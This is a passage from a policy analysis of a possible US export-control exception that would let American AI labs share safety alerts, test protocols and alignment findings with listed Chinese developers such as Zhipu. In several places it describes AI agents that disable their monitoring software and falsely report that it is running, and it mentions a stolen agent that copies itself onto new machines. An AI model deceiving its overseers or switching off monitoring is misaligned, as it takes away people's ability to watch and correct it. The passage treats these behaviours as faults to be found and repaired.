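BIS also had a different aim from supporters of an AI safety exception. It wanted American carriers to stop using Huawei equipment, and it turned down requests to cover newer models because the temporary license was meant to give customers time to switch away from Huawei. An AI safety exception would have no such end point. Its supporters expect American and Chinese developers to keep building similar systems and finding similar faults.

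American companies also had a direct stake in the Huawei permissions. Carriers needed patches, and manufacturers did not want to be left out while Huawei shaped 5G standards. A lab that warns Zhipu gets no comparable commercial benefit and may help a competitor, so it has less reason to lobby BIS for permission. Companies that run Zhipu's models have a stronger interest. When Hugging Face used one to contain a cyberattack in July 2026, its position was similar to that of a rural carrier with Huawei equipment, because a fault in a listed company's product could have harmed an American company.

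## How narrowly could an exception be written?

BIS could write an exception that leaves out model weights, source code and training recipes, but it would permit little that the rules now forbid. Developers that are not on the Entity List, such as DeepSeek, can probably receive most safety material already. For a listed developer such as Zhipu, a narrow exception would add trimmed logs, test procedures without their questions, and findings detailed enough to act on. Whether the exception could apply to Zhipu at all depends on its legal form, because an ordinary license exception does not cover exports to listed companies.

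### Choosing a legal form

Two sections of the EAR restrict the use of license exceptions for exports to listed organizations. Under § 744.11, BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, an exporter may use an exception only if the recipient's own entry authorizes it. The July 2026 text of § 744.16 is stricter and allows exceptions for listed recipients in only two cases: when BIS listed the organization under a separate provision, and when certain items that help keep civil aviation safe are going to a listed organization in India or Pakistan.

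The aviation case is a useful precedent. BIS accepted that passenger aircraft safety could justify an exception even for organizations it distrusts, and it wrote that exception into the general section instead of amending each entry. It could add a line for AI safety in the same place, but it would have to change both sections, because a careful lawyer won't rely on an exception in one while the other still forbids the transfer.

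| Form | Would it reach Zhipu? | Control that BIS keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary license exception | No | Conditions and records | It helps only developers who mostly don't need it |
| License exception plus a line in both Entity List sections | Yes | Conditions and records | BIS can switch it off for one lab by letter |
| Exclusion from the EAR | Yes | Very little after the transfer | BIS can't easily limit what the recipient does next |
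| General license | Yes, if the order lifts Entity List requirements | Conditions and an end date | Labs can't count on renewal |
| Carve-out in Zhipu's entry | Yes | Conditions for that recipient | Several departments must agree, one entry at a time |

An exclusion covers the most recipients, which is why BIS eventually chose one for standards work. The 2022 permission covered only organizations that BIS had listed under § 744.11. As BIS (2024) explained, it had listed more than 400 others on different grounds since June 2020, and the permission also did not cover restricted parties outside the list, such as military end users. One standards organization expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that listed parties might attend. The exclusion solved this because nobody needs a license to share information outside the EAR, whoever attends.

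That suits material being prepared for publication. But if Zhipu passed a confidential alignment finding to a military laboratory, BIS would have few conditions to enforce.

A drafter also has to consider where to place an exclusion, because excluding information from one control list entry does not take it out of the EAR. The entry for intrusion-software know-how, for example, excludes vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. That exclusion applies to government and private recipients alike, according to Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022), whereas the matching license exception depends on the recipient. But the excluded know-how becomes EAR99, according to BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), and the Entity List can still require a license for it. A similar exclusion for alignment findings would not make it easier to share them with Zhipu,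 which is on the Entity List, since most of them are probably EAR99 already.

A license exception with a matching line in both Entity List sections is the best form for a standing permission. It covers listed developers while keeping the material under the EAR, so BIS can attach conditions. BIS could test the same wording in a general license. The carve-out suits a single developer. Zhipu could request one itself, because § 744.16 lets a listed organization ask the interagency committee to modify its entry.

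The exception would still be vulnerable to an "is informed" letter, which can limit a company's use of license exceptions as well as impose a license requirement. Just Security warns that any lab could face action like the June controls on Anthropic. A lab that received such a letter about a model would need to know whether it could still phone Zhipu about a fault.

### What BIS cannot permit by itself

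A BIS exception would leave other departments' rules in place. Bloomfield and colleagues recognize that the State Department would need to create its own exemption for test material about pathogens modified for military use. The Energy Department would have to make a similar change for questions about enriching uranium. BIS can avoid the need for both changes by keeping weapons details out of the exception, but labs would then have to leave the most sensitive tests out of any exchange.

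Treasury sanctions are harder to address in an exception because they depend on who the recipient is. Cremean describes how the Treasury freezes its targets' assets and restricts trade with them. If it had carried out Bessent's July threat to sanction Moonshot, a lab with BIS's permission to send Moonshot a safety memo would still have had to check the sanctions. Even an exclusion would leave the EAR's ban on supporting weapons work in place, as CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics of AI Export Controls* makes clear.

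### Purpose, content and effect

"Safety information" needs a definition that a lawyer can apply to a file. BIS could define it by why the lab sends the material, by what the material contains, or by what it does for the recipient.

A purpose test would permit anything a lab sends for safety. BIS already uses one in cybersecurity. Its definition of vulnerability disclosure, quoted in HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry & Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021), covers only communication "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". That works fairly well for software, where a flaw usually has an owner and can be repaired. Even so, BIS's guidance on its cyber rule has 34 questions, including whether the definitions cover routine sharing unrelated to a particular incident, and whether an expert may train a foreign partner's staff if local officials attend.

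The boundaries of AI safety work are less clear. An exception based on the sender's purpose would have let a lab send a Chinese competitor the full method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as long as the lab honestly meant to improve safety. The sender's purpose also doesn't bind the recipient, which may use a safety test to check its agent one month and to train it the next.

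Under eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, an exporter can't use BIS's cybersecurity exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission. An equivalent rule for AI would prevent exporters from using the exception to send anything to a recipient who will use it to build stronger models. That would disqualify nearly all AI developers, because building stronger models is what they do.

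A content test would use a closed list of permitted items instead of judging motives. The standards exclusion in BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity* has such a list, which covers EAR99 items, items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, and a few specified kinds of encryption and spacecraft technology. A lawyer can check a file against the list without guessing anyone's intent. But lists go out of date. BIS issued this one in July 2024 and had to add the spacecraft items that October.

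A label also doesn't show how much a file contains. One "evaluation protocol" might be two pages of procedure, and another might be 10,000 scored office tasks that a competitor could use to train an agent. Both would qualify if the only requirement were that the file be an evaluation protocol.

An effect test would permit any material that would not significantly advance AI capabilities. This directly addresses the main objection to sharing, but a lab could rarely apply the test with confidence because it would have to predict what engineers at a recipient such as Zhipu could do with the material. If officials later disagreed with the prediction, the lab might have broken the law. Experimenting on its own model would help the lab assess a planned release, but there wouldn't be time for this before an urgent alert.

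Officials are better placed than exporters to judge effects, because they can spend months on the question and consult other departments, while an engineer with a faulty agent has only an afternoon. The 2018 Act also requires officials to consider how a technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. Cremean uses these considerations to argue for narrow AI controls.

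The three tests therefore work better at different stages. BIS can use likely effects to decide what goes on the list. The lab can then check its file against the list and use the safety purpose to decide what to leave out. The standards exclusion already combines a list with a purpose and an intention to publish. A clause for confidential AI material needs a substitute for that intention, and the most practical one is an explicit list of forbidden content.

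### A specimen clause

The wording below is one way to write the exception. It assumes that BIS uses a license exception and amends both Entity List sections to match.

1. An American AI developer may send a permitted item to an eligible recipient without a license, even if the recipient is on the Entity List.
2. The permitted items are incident templates; incident alerts, with log excerpts; evaluation protocols, with no more than ten sample tasks; and alignment findings that explain what causes a dangerous tendency or outline how to prevent it.
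3. No item may contain model weights, source code, training data, a training recipe (including reward settings), or details that would help someone make or use a weapon. Nor may it contain instructions for exploiting a weakness that the sender knows is unrepaired in any product other than the recipient's.
4. The sender must leave out anything that the recipient does not need in order to find, contain or prevent the fault or tendency in question.
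5. An eligible recipient is a company that develops or runs AI models for civilian customers. A company on the Entity List qualifies only if BIS names it in an annex. Government bodies and anyone acting for them do not qualify.
6. The permission covers only information that is EAR99 or that BIS controls solely for anti-terrorism reasons. It also covers information about AI models that BIS later adds to the control list, unless the new entry expressly rules this out.
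7. An "is informed" letter suspends the permission only if the letter says so.
8. The permission expires after two years unless BIS renews it. Expiry does not make earlier transfers unlawful.

The fourth paragraph borrows from cybersecurity, where the definition of incident response covers only "necessary information". Engineers already limit what they share in this way in some confidential settings. One commenter on the standards rules described "plugfests", private events where competitors test unreleased products against each other. When two companies' products won't connect, they typically exchange only what each needs to find the cause.

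The rule on who could receive the information was the hardest part to draft. A condition that excluded any company involved in activities contrary to US national security would exclude everyone on the Entity List, because that is the usual ground for listing. BIS would therefore have to name the listed companies it is willing to include and defend each choice. The departments that put Zhipu on the list could object then, so this wording would only delay the political argument.

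BIS has defined private companies before. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), its since-rescinded rule on model weights, defined a private-sector user as an individual not acting for a foreign government, or a commercial firm not wholly owned or controlled by one. The cybersecurity exception instead defines government users, and includes government-operated research institutions. Either approach might exclude BAAI, even though its conferences bring several Chinese developers together.

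If the exception covered companies that run models as well as those that build them, the American lab could warn a Chinese bank directly. A bank with its own copy of an open model may be the only party able to switch that copy off. The cybersecurity exception already gives favorable treatment to banks, including those in China.

The annex would also need to state whether a listed company's subsidiaries qualify, in case the Bureau of Industry and Security lets its suspended rule on half-owned affiliates take effect in January.

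### Six items put to the test

In each case, the lab wants to send the item to Zhipu, and BIS has named Zhipu in the annex. The last two concern deceptive behavior, such as the agent's false report that its monitoring software was running.

| Item | May the lab send it? | License needed without the clause? | Where a lawyer would hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank incident template | Yes | Probably not | Nowhere |
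| Urgent alert with logs | Yes, after trimming the logs | Probably, for the logs | Whether the excerpts still contain anything forbidden |
| Test protocol without its questions | Yes | Probably | Unpublished ways of drawing out a model's abilities |
| The same protocol with its questions | No, beyond ten harmless samples | Yes | Which samples are harmless |
| Finding on the causes of deception | Yes | Yes, if it has useful detail | How much evidence to include |
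| Training method that prevents deception | In outline only | Yes, if it explains how to change a model | Where an outline becomes a recipe |

The answer for the template is clear, but Zhipu could almost certainly have received it without an exception, because a blank form contains no information about how to build or change anything.

**The alert with logs** is harder, because raw logs mix useful evidence with material that the clause forbids. Given the tests Just Security reported, a lawyer can't assume a log is harmless just because a model produced it. The lab can make the lawyer's job easier by selecting the relevant lines before the review. If Zhipu needs only 200 lines of a 40,000-line log to recognize the fault, the lawyer has to read only those 200. The lab can send the warning without logs in the meantime.

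BIS could also borrow the definition of "digital artifacts" from its cybersecurity exception. The definition covers items found on a computer system that show how the system was used, compromised or otherwise affected. Agent logs fit that description well. BIS currently uses the term for evidence that companies send to police and courts in certain countries, so it would have to apply the definition to a new purpose, but it would need to change little of the wording.

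Under BIS's cyber guidance, attack know-how in the logs counts as EAR99 if the lab sends it to help repair a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The specimen clause could then cover an excerpt that helps Zhipu fix its own server. Oddly, the same excerpt might keep its stricter classification and fall outside the clause if Zhipu wanted it only to understand why the agent attacked.

The rule on unrepaired weaknesses raises a different doubt. The lab traced the monitoring fault to a widely used training method, so it has good reason to suspect that other developers' agents share it. A cautious lawyer might treat that suspicion as knowledge and withhold the instructions that trigger the fault indefinitely. Waiting for repairs wouldn't always help, since some users of open models never upgrade their copies. BIS could reduce the problem by applying the rule only when the lab knows of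 a particular unrepaired product, but that would let more of the dangerous details through.

**The protocol without its questions** is mostly straightforward. It might explain how to set up an agent with monitoring software, what the agent must be able to reach, and how to score an attempt to switch the software off. Elicitation methods are less clear, because the clause neither permits nor forbids them by name. Under the fourth paragraph, even an unpublished method could probably be sent despite the leakage, because Zhipu needs it to interpret a low score. BIS would do better to allow only published methods, even though some protocols would then be less reliable.

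The exception would clearly not cover the protocol with all its questions included. The limit of ten samples is arbitrary, but a lawyer can easily apply it, while "a reasonable number" would lead to an argument each time. Any sample about pathogens or nuclear material would still need a separate check under the other departments' rules.

For the finding on causes, the lab may tell Zhipu that agents learn to give false reports when developers reward them only for finishing tasks. Zhipu's engineers will reasonably ask how the lab knows. A chart showing the reward settings for 30 versions of the agent would be convincing evidence, but it would also reveal much of the training recipe. The lab could instead report that changing one kind of reward cut false reports from, say, 12 percent of runs to 1 percent. Zhipu would then know what to investigate and how much difference it might make.

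The clause is least certain about the training method. "Penalize the agent when its report doesn't match the monitoring log" is an outline, while a recipe would give the size of the penalty, the stage of training at which it starts and the examples the lab used. Advice to start the penalty early and raise it gradually is harder to classify. One workable rule is that an outline becomes a recipe once an engineer could apply it without running her own experiments to choose the settings. Specialists could still disagree about whether a description meets that test, so the lab would probably need an individual license for anything close to the exact repair.

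### How much would such a clause permit?

The sample clause would permit almost nothing new for DeepSeek. An overcautious lawyer might even treat the clause's forbidden list as a guide to what is unlawful and block transfers that need no license. BIS would have to state plainly that the clause only adds a permission.

For Zhipu, the exception would permit parts of the log excerpts, the test procedure, the evidence behind a finding and the outline of a repair. Engineers would discuss these after a warning that gave no details. The exact repair, which could remove the fault fastest, would still need a license.

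The earlier illustrative model gives a good reason to be strict with listed developers. In it, telling only the listed companies brought a quarter of the benefit. If the finding spread from them to the rest of the industry, sharing would be worthwhile only if it gave away less than about two days of the American lead, instead of nine. A general finding might stay within that limit, but an exact repair with its reward settings probably wouldn't.

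Experience with standards suggests that the exception shouldn't be too narrow. In 2024 BIS agreed with commenters that its 2022 permission was too narrow for companies to take part freely, because they were still unsure whether they needed licenses for what they shared. Commenters also warned that listed companies, if shut out, might not disclose the security flaws they found. Similarly, a lab that has to pay lawyers to decide whether something is an outline or a recipe may not contact Zhipu at all, and then it won't learn what Zhipu has found.

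BIS responded by widening the permission because it judged that losing American influence over standards was a greater threat to national security than releasing low-level technology. That motive is weaker for AI safety information, because a safer agent at Zhipu benefits the United States less directly. Officials may therefore prefer a narrow clause that labs seldom use to a broader one that occasionally lets a valuable method out.

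A narrow clause would matter much more if the controls became broader. If BIS put the know-how for building powerful models on the control list, a lab might need a license to share an alignment finding even with DeepSeek. A clause limited to EAR99 information would then stop covering the finding just when the lab needed it. The second half of the sixth paragraph is meant to prevent that, although BIS could still exclude the permission when it wrote the new entry.

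## How could an exception be policed?

An exception for safety information would have to rely mostly on checks inside the lab, with BIS reviewing the records afterwards. Officials can look for a machine shipped to the wrong buyer, but nobody can take back an alignment memo once it is sent, and Zhipu's engineers could copy it without leaving a trace that the US could find. The lab would also decide whether its memo is a permitted finding or a forbidden training recipe.

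Labs would have less motive to abuse an exception than chip sellers, who earn money on a doubtful shipment, because a lab usually earns nothing from a safety memo. Most improper releases would probably come from carelessness, which a second reader can often catch. A lab with a commercial partner in China would need closer monitoring, because it could pass the partner a useful method and call it safety work.

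### Checks before release

BIS already runs a graduated system of advance checks for encryption, under a license exception called ENC. For the least sensitive products, BIS's *License Exception ENC* lets exporters do their own classification and report once a year. BIS's *Annual self-classification* explains that the report is a spreadsheet in a format BIS prescribes. For more sensitive products, such as unpublished encryption source code, the exporter has to ask BIS for a classification and then report its sales twice a year. The exporter can ship some products to favored countries as soon as it files its request, but must wait 30 days before shipping them to most others, including China.

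The 30-day wait is the most useful part of the encryption rules to copy, because it gives officials time to object and gives the exporter a date on which it can go ahead. The rules also bring in technical knowledge from outside BIS, because a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, home of the National Security Agency, reviews the requests and reports that BIS receives.

Safety information would require more work per transfer than encryption products do, because a company classifies an encryption product once and may sell it for years, whereas nearly every safety memo is new. BIS could reduce this work by reviewing a test protocol once and letting the lab send minor updates. It already does something similar for encryption products it has classified. If a company only lengthens the keys, it can export the upgrade after certifying to BIS that it has made no other encryption changes.

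CAISI would be the natural technical reviewer because its staff could test a model's capabilities before and after applying a finding, which few export officials could do. Two to six weeks seems realistic for a test suite, if CAISI had staff available.

A panel inside the lab can work much faster. It needs at least a lawyer and a capabilities researcher, neither of them from the team that wants to send the material. The researcher may well be more important, because someone who trains models may notice that a chart of reward settings, which the alignment team included as evidence for its finding, could save the recipient three months of work.

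### Controls at the moment of sending

A lab should register its contacts at Chinese developers before it has anything urgent to tell them, because it can take days to check who employs a new contact, who owns that company, and whether it is on the Entity List.

The engineers' phone call to Hangzhou is fast, but an ordinary call leaves an auditor no record of what was said. The lab could give only the warning by phone and put anything technical into a written channel that stores what each side sent. It should also keep the unredacted logs so that an auditor can compare them with the excerpt sent to China.

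Another easy precaution is to put a different marker in each recipient's copy, such as a meaningless string of characters in a test file. If the string turns up at another company, the lab knows whose copy leaked. This doesn't help if an engineer explains the idea to a friend in her own words.

### How much delay each control adds

The 30-day wait below comes from the encryption rules. The other figures are rough estimates for a lab that has prepared in advance.

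| Control | Added delay | Workable for an urgent alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy to BIS when the lab sends the message | Minutes | Yes |
| Check against a list of registered recipients | Minutes | Yes |
| On-call panel of two people | Two to four hours | Usually |
| Redaction of a short log excerpt | One to three hours | Yes, if the bare warning goes first |
| Scheduled panel meeting | Two to five working days | No |
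| Notice to BIS with a waiting period | 30 days | No |
| CAISI technical review | Two to six weeks | No |
| Records, reports and audits | None | Yes |

Suppose thieves have stolen an agent that copies itself onto new machines, and the number of copies doubles every 12 hours. During a three-hour check by the on-call panel, the number grows by about 19 percent. During a three-day wait for a scheduled meeting, it grows 64-fold, and a 30-day notice would take too long to be of any use.

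The same 30-day wait matters much less for a research paper. If the lab would otherwise publish its alignment finding in a year, the wait takes up 8 percent of the head start that a private copy gives the developer. The monitoring fault falls in between. Its publication is three months away, so the wait would take up a third of the warning time, which is too much for the alert but tolerable for the test suite.

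### Records, reports and penalties

The 2024 general license for deemed exports shows what BIS requires when it gives up advance review. Under BIS's *Reporting on GAAFET General License*, a company that uses the license for advanced-transistor technology must report by February 1 each year on what it shared in the previous calendar year, with whom and for what product. Reports on quantum technology must give more detail about the foreign employee. eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* requires all the information about that person that a license application would contain.

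Both versions require a further report within 30 days after a covered employee from China or certain other countries leaves. Because BIS can't take back what the employee has learned, it requires the company to say, if it knows, whether the employee is going to work in one of those countries.

Annual reports are too slow for AI. BIS might not learn of a release made on January 2 until 13 months later, when the recipient could have developed two newer models. Giving BIS a copy of each release when it is sent, and a summary twice a year, would be little extra work for a lab. BIS would also need to report separately to Congress on how labs used the exception. A 2025 law requires BIS to report each year on end-use checks and on license applications involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*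 (2025), but releases under an exception would not appear among those applications.

Small audits would often miss serious mistakes. If two of a lab's 100 releases contained them, an auditor who read ten at random would have a 19 percent chance of finding at least one. The Commerce Department's inspector general checked 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved over five years and found no improper approvals, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China, report says*. Even if the inspectors chose at random, a clean result from 76 files is compatible with an error rate of nearly 4 percent. Labs would probably make few enough releases for auditors to read them all.

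BIS punishes violations, including those involving low-level items. It imposed a $1.7 million penalty on Coastal, a maker of semiconductor equipment, over EAR99 items that reached two listed units of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, according to Mondaq's *BIS settles with semiconductor equipment manufacturer that exported EAR99 technology*. BIS alleged that Coastal had no formal compliance policies or didn't know it needed a license. BIS suspended the penalty for a year because the company had little money.

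Civil fines are poorly suited to a memo shared for free. Under the 2018 Act, the maximum civil penalty for a violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay the statutory maximum, $252 million, for sending chipmaking equipment to a listed company. A free memo has no price, so the fine for sending Zhipu a valuable training method might be a few hundred thousand dollars, unless BIS could persuade a court to put a value on the method. Prison is a stronger threat, but it applies only to willful violations.

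BIS could also take the exception away from a careless lab. It already ties such permissions to a company's conduct. When it fined the engineering company Exyte $1.5 million over transfers to SMIC, it made prompt payment a condition of Exyte's licenses and license exceptions, according to JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*. But if the lab earns nothing from sending alerts, a ban would hurt the developers it would have warned more than the lab itself. Requiring the lab to retrain its staff and submit to outside review for a year would probably do more good.

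### Onward transfer inside China

The Exyte case shows that BIS can penalize transfers that take place entirely within China, but finding them is harder. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. An officer can visit a factory and count the machines, but a visit to Zhipu would not reveal who had read a memo.

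A Chinese developer could sign a promise not to share the material with the armed forces but might be unable to keep it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and a company under such an order probably couldn't tell an American competitor. The promise is still worth having because it gives an honest recipient a reason to limit copies and makes a deliberate breach easier to prove, but it doesn't protect a lab that had good reason to disbelieve it.

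The American lab can honestly promise BIS less than officials would like. It can state what it sent, to whom, and what the recipient signed, and it can promise to stop sharing if it learns of a breach. It can also verify some of what happens next, for example by connecting to the developer's hosted agent and checking whether the monitoring fault is gone, but it can't verify that no copy reached a military laboratory.

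BIS should therefore write the list of permitted items as if the Chinese military will read all of them. A warning that AI agents may disable their monitoring meets that standard fairly easily. A full test suite is a closer call, and officials would have to rule on it before the lab sent it.

### What BIS and CAISI can handle

BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, roughly the same as in 2024 but well above the 38 days of fiscal 2023. That average covers only completed applications. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a US-China Business Council survey of companies with business in China, reports that some licenses had been pending for one to two years.

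CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 technology exporters in early 2026, found a median review time of 210 days among 20 firms for which China was a main market. Several said that BIS's leaders were holding China applications at the final stage. The firms had volunteered through trade associations that want faster licensing, so the typical wait may be shorter. CSIS also heard of particularly long delays for deemed exports. Under the EAR, BIS has nine days for its first look at an application, other departments have 30 days to respond, and the whole process has a 90-day limit. Even a review that met these deadlines would be too slow for an alert.

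Staffing is part of the problem. Tom's Hardware's *export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* links the longer waits to those losses and a more complex caseload. In 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS, 10.5 percent of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Congress's auditors found that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016, despite a growing workload (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says*, 2025).

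Civil and criminal penalties for export violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, by BIS's count. But in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials said the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that Commerce is putting more weight on enforcement while engaging less with industry. That is a poor combination for a new exception, because labs would need answers about what it covers before they dared to use it.

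BIS should be able to handle the volume of filings. If ten labs each sent two a month, the 240 filings a year would add less than 1 percent to its caseload. Its shortage of expertise is a bigger problem. Exporters told CSIS that BIS lacks people who know enough about semiconductors, which it has controlled for years. It probably has fewer who could spot a valuable reward setting in a 40-page memo.

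CAISI has those people, but not many. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, including a government technology loan. Transformer also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for recent models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

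CAISI's independence is also in doubt. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information). The move might bring CAISI money and attention. It would also put the technical review of a memo for Zhipu close to the people who manage trade talks with Beijing, who might block or approve the memo for reasons unrelated to its content.

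### A two-speed arrangement

BIS could set different terms for urgent alerts and for everything else.

A capabilities researcher and a lawyer, both on call at the lab, would approve each alert. The lab would send it to a registered contact, with no more than a short log excerpt, and notify BIS at the same time. BIS would not have to approve the first message but could order the lab to send nothing further. The lab would file a fuller explanation within five days.

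Evaluation protocols and alignment findings would follow the encryption model. The lab would file the document itself with BIS, which would pass it to CAISI. If neither objected, the lab could send the document after 30 days. Twice a year, the lab would report what it had sent and what the recipients had done with it.

The boundary between alerts and alignment findings would cause trouble within minutes of the first call. Suppose the engineer in Hangzhou hears that her agents may be disabling their monitoring and asks how to stop them. Advice to move the monitoring to another machine belongs with the alert, because it helps her contain the fault. Advice on changing the agents' rewards is an alignment finding and has to wait a month, though it might be what she needs most. BIS could let labs answer questions about containment for, say, a week after an alert. The labs' engineers would still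 have to stop when a conversation moved beyond containment, and some would keep talking.

A different problem with the 30-day clock is that if officials are too busy to read the filings, the lab's own panel is the only real check. If BIS instead treated silence as refusal, findings for listed companies might wait as long as other China applications do. Officials might also object by habit. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licenses for exports to listed companies, all for unusual situations such as winding down a business in a sanctioned country. Treating silence as permission is the better choice for general findings, because wrongly allowing one gives away little. For test suites with many tasks, BIS could reasonably require an explicit answer.

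The duty to notify BIS might also discourage alerts, since the June controls on Anthropic gave labs a reason to keep their faults from the Commerce Department. If BIS shared alerts with the National Security Agency, as it shares encryption filings, American intelligence would learn of unrepaired faults in software that Chinese banks run. A Chinese developer that suspected this might refuse to confirm that its agent had the fault. BIS could ask only for the time, the recipient and the type of incident, and leave the text at the lab for five days. That would protect the recipient while it made repairs, but during those days officials couldn't tell whether the alert contained something it shouldn't.

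## Could other legal routes do the same work?

Other legal routes could permit most of the sharing that an exception would allow, and publication would be a better route for many alignment findings. These routes are weakest in the hours after an alert to a listed company such as Zhipu, when its engineers ask questions whose answers need a license but are too sensitive to publish. The table compares the routes with an exception like the specimen clause, enforced through the two-speed arrangement.

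| Route | Speed | Confidentiality | Legal certainty | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Hours for alerts, a month for the rest | Good, though BIS sees the material | Good, unless BIS sends a letter | Limited by the list of permitted items |
| Publication | Minutes | None | Very high | Everyone gets the material |
| BIS guidance | A month or more to obtain, then immediate | Good | Moderate | Depends on what the lab sends |
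| Multi-year license | Months to obtain, then immediate | Good | High for the named parties | BIS can set limits for each recipient |
| Governments | Days or longer | Officials in both countries see it | High for the lab | Officials choose who receives it |
| Third-country institute | Weeks or months | Moderate | Low if it forwards American material | Low if it does its own research |

### Publishing the material

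If the lab posts its finding online, Zhipu can read it the same day, and so can any small developer whose engineers the lab has never met. Attackers can read it too, so this route doesn't suit the instructions that trigger the monitoring fault.

A lab can also share some material privately before it publishes. *Published*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, treats a manuscript, dataset or algorithm as published when someone submits it to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as the sender intends it to become public if accepted. The section makes no exception for co-authors at listed companies, so a Zhipu scientist who co-wrote the paper on the monitoring fault could probably see the draft months before other readers.

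The lab must actually intend to publish, though. In its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities* (2019), BIS told companies that they needed a license to exchange draft papers with Huawei if they didn't intend to make the contents public. A lab that named a Zhipu scientist as co-author and then shelved the paper would have trouble defending the transfer.

### Asking BIS what the rules already allow

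BIS could publish guidance confirming, for example, that a bare warning about an AI agent is not "technology" under the EAR. The lab could then warn Zhipu without a license. Guidance can't authorize anything that the EAR restrict, so it wouldn't let the lab send Zhipu the full alignment memo. It would mainly stop lawyers from blocking exchanges that are already lawful, including most exchanges with DeepSeek.

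Bloomfield and colleagues recommend guidance on biosecurity tests as the first step, before any exception. BIS could issue it without amending the EAR, and every lab could rely on the same examples.

A lab can also ask BIS about its own case. BIS's rules give the agency 14 days to classify an item and 30 days to answer a request for an advisory opinion. A classification of EAR99 would largely settle whether the lab may send its test suite to DeepSeek, but it wouldn't help with Zhipu. To find out whether a particular transfer needs a license, the lab has to give BIS all available information about the recipient and the intended use, which is a lot to disclose about a fault the lab hasn't repaired.

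An opinion also gives limited protection. It covers only BIS's reading of the EAR, so the State and Energy Departments can disagree. BIS can also change its mind. Its three opinions on remote access were still on its website when the Commerce Department took the opposite position in June 2026. BIS also rarely publishes opinions. Its list has only four from after 2014, the newest from September 2023.

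Informal promises not to enforce a rule are weaker still. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce its rule on model weights, but left the rule in the regulations for another 18 months. A lab's lawyers would want written guidance with examples similar to the file they are reviewing.

### A license for named parties

BIS can issue a license that lasts several years and covers repeated transfers to named recipients. Once the lab has a license for Zhipu, it could send a memo the day its engineers finish it. The license could also cover exact repairs with reward settings, which would be too risky to permit for every lab and every recipient. If Zhipu misused the material, BIS could revoke the license without affecting anyone else.

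The license is hard to get. In the CSIS survey, only 22 percent of exporters reported average review times within the legal limit, and a third reported averages of more than 300 days. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications, an expense that a small lab may be unable to afford. If a lab discovers a fault during the wait, it cannot yet use the license to share information about it.

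According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters can ask BIS to prioritize applications that they urgently need approved to protect national security or the safety of life and property. The firm gives the example of support for American and allied military operations. An application concerning a stolen agent that was attacking hospitals might qualify, but one concerning a monitoring fault that had not yet harmed anyone would be harder to justify. Either way, the lab would have to wait for a decision.

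Separate licenses would also create more work for BIS. If ten labs each wanted to reach three listed developers, BIS might have to issue 30 licenses, almost twice the 16 it granted for listed companies in the last nine months of 2025. An exception that named the three developers in an annex would require three decisions, one for each developer. But if officials aren't willing to license even one lab to write to Zhipu, they are unlikely to name Zhipu in an annex that covers every lab.

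### Governments and third countries

A lab can give CAISI's American staff a full account of a fault without making an export. Officials can then decide what to tell Beijing, perhaps through the new incident channel. This route suits an incident that Beijing might mistake for an attack. It is a poor way to deliver technical help, because the lab can't control which Chinese offices see the material or whether it reaches the developer.

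The lab could not easily avoid the delay by sending the material to a Chinese ministry. An existing license exception covers some exports to foreign agencies, but Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the agency must be working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefense. The agency must also use the material for official rather than commercial purposes, so it could not pass a repair to Zhipu for use in the company's products.

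Sending the lab's unpublished memo to Zhipu through a research institute in a third country, such as Singapore, would not avoid the need for a license. American technology stays subject to the EAR abroad, so the institute would need a license to forward the memo. The lab could also be liable if it knew of the plan when it sent the memo to the institute.

The institute would have more freedom if it did its own work. According to CSET, US export controls don't cover foreigners' activities abroad when the items involved are foreign-made and not subject to American jurisdiction. If the American lab published a general warning and the institute's researchers wrote their own test for the fault, they could probably give that test to Zhipu without a US license, and the lab's reward settings would stay private. Chinese developers might also accept a test from Singapore more readily than one that came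 with conditions written by BIS. But the institute would need weeks, staff and computing power to repeat work the lab had already done.

### Would an exception make everything else look forbidden?

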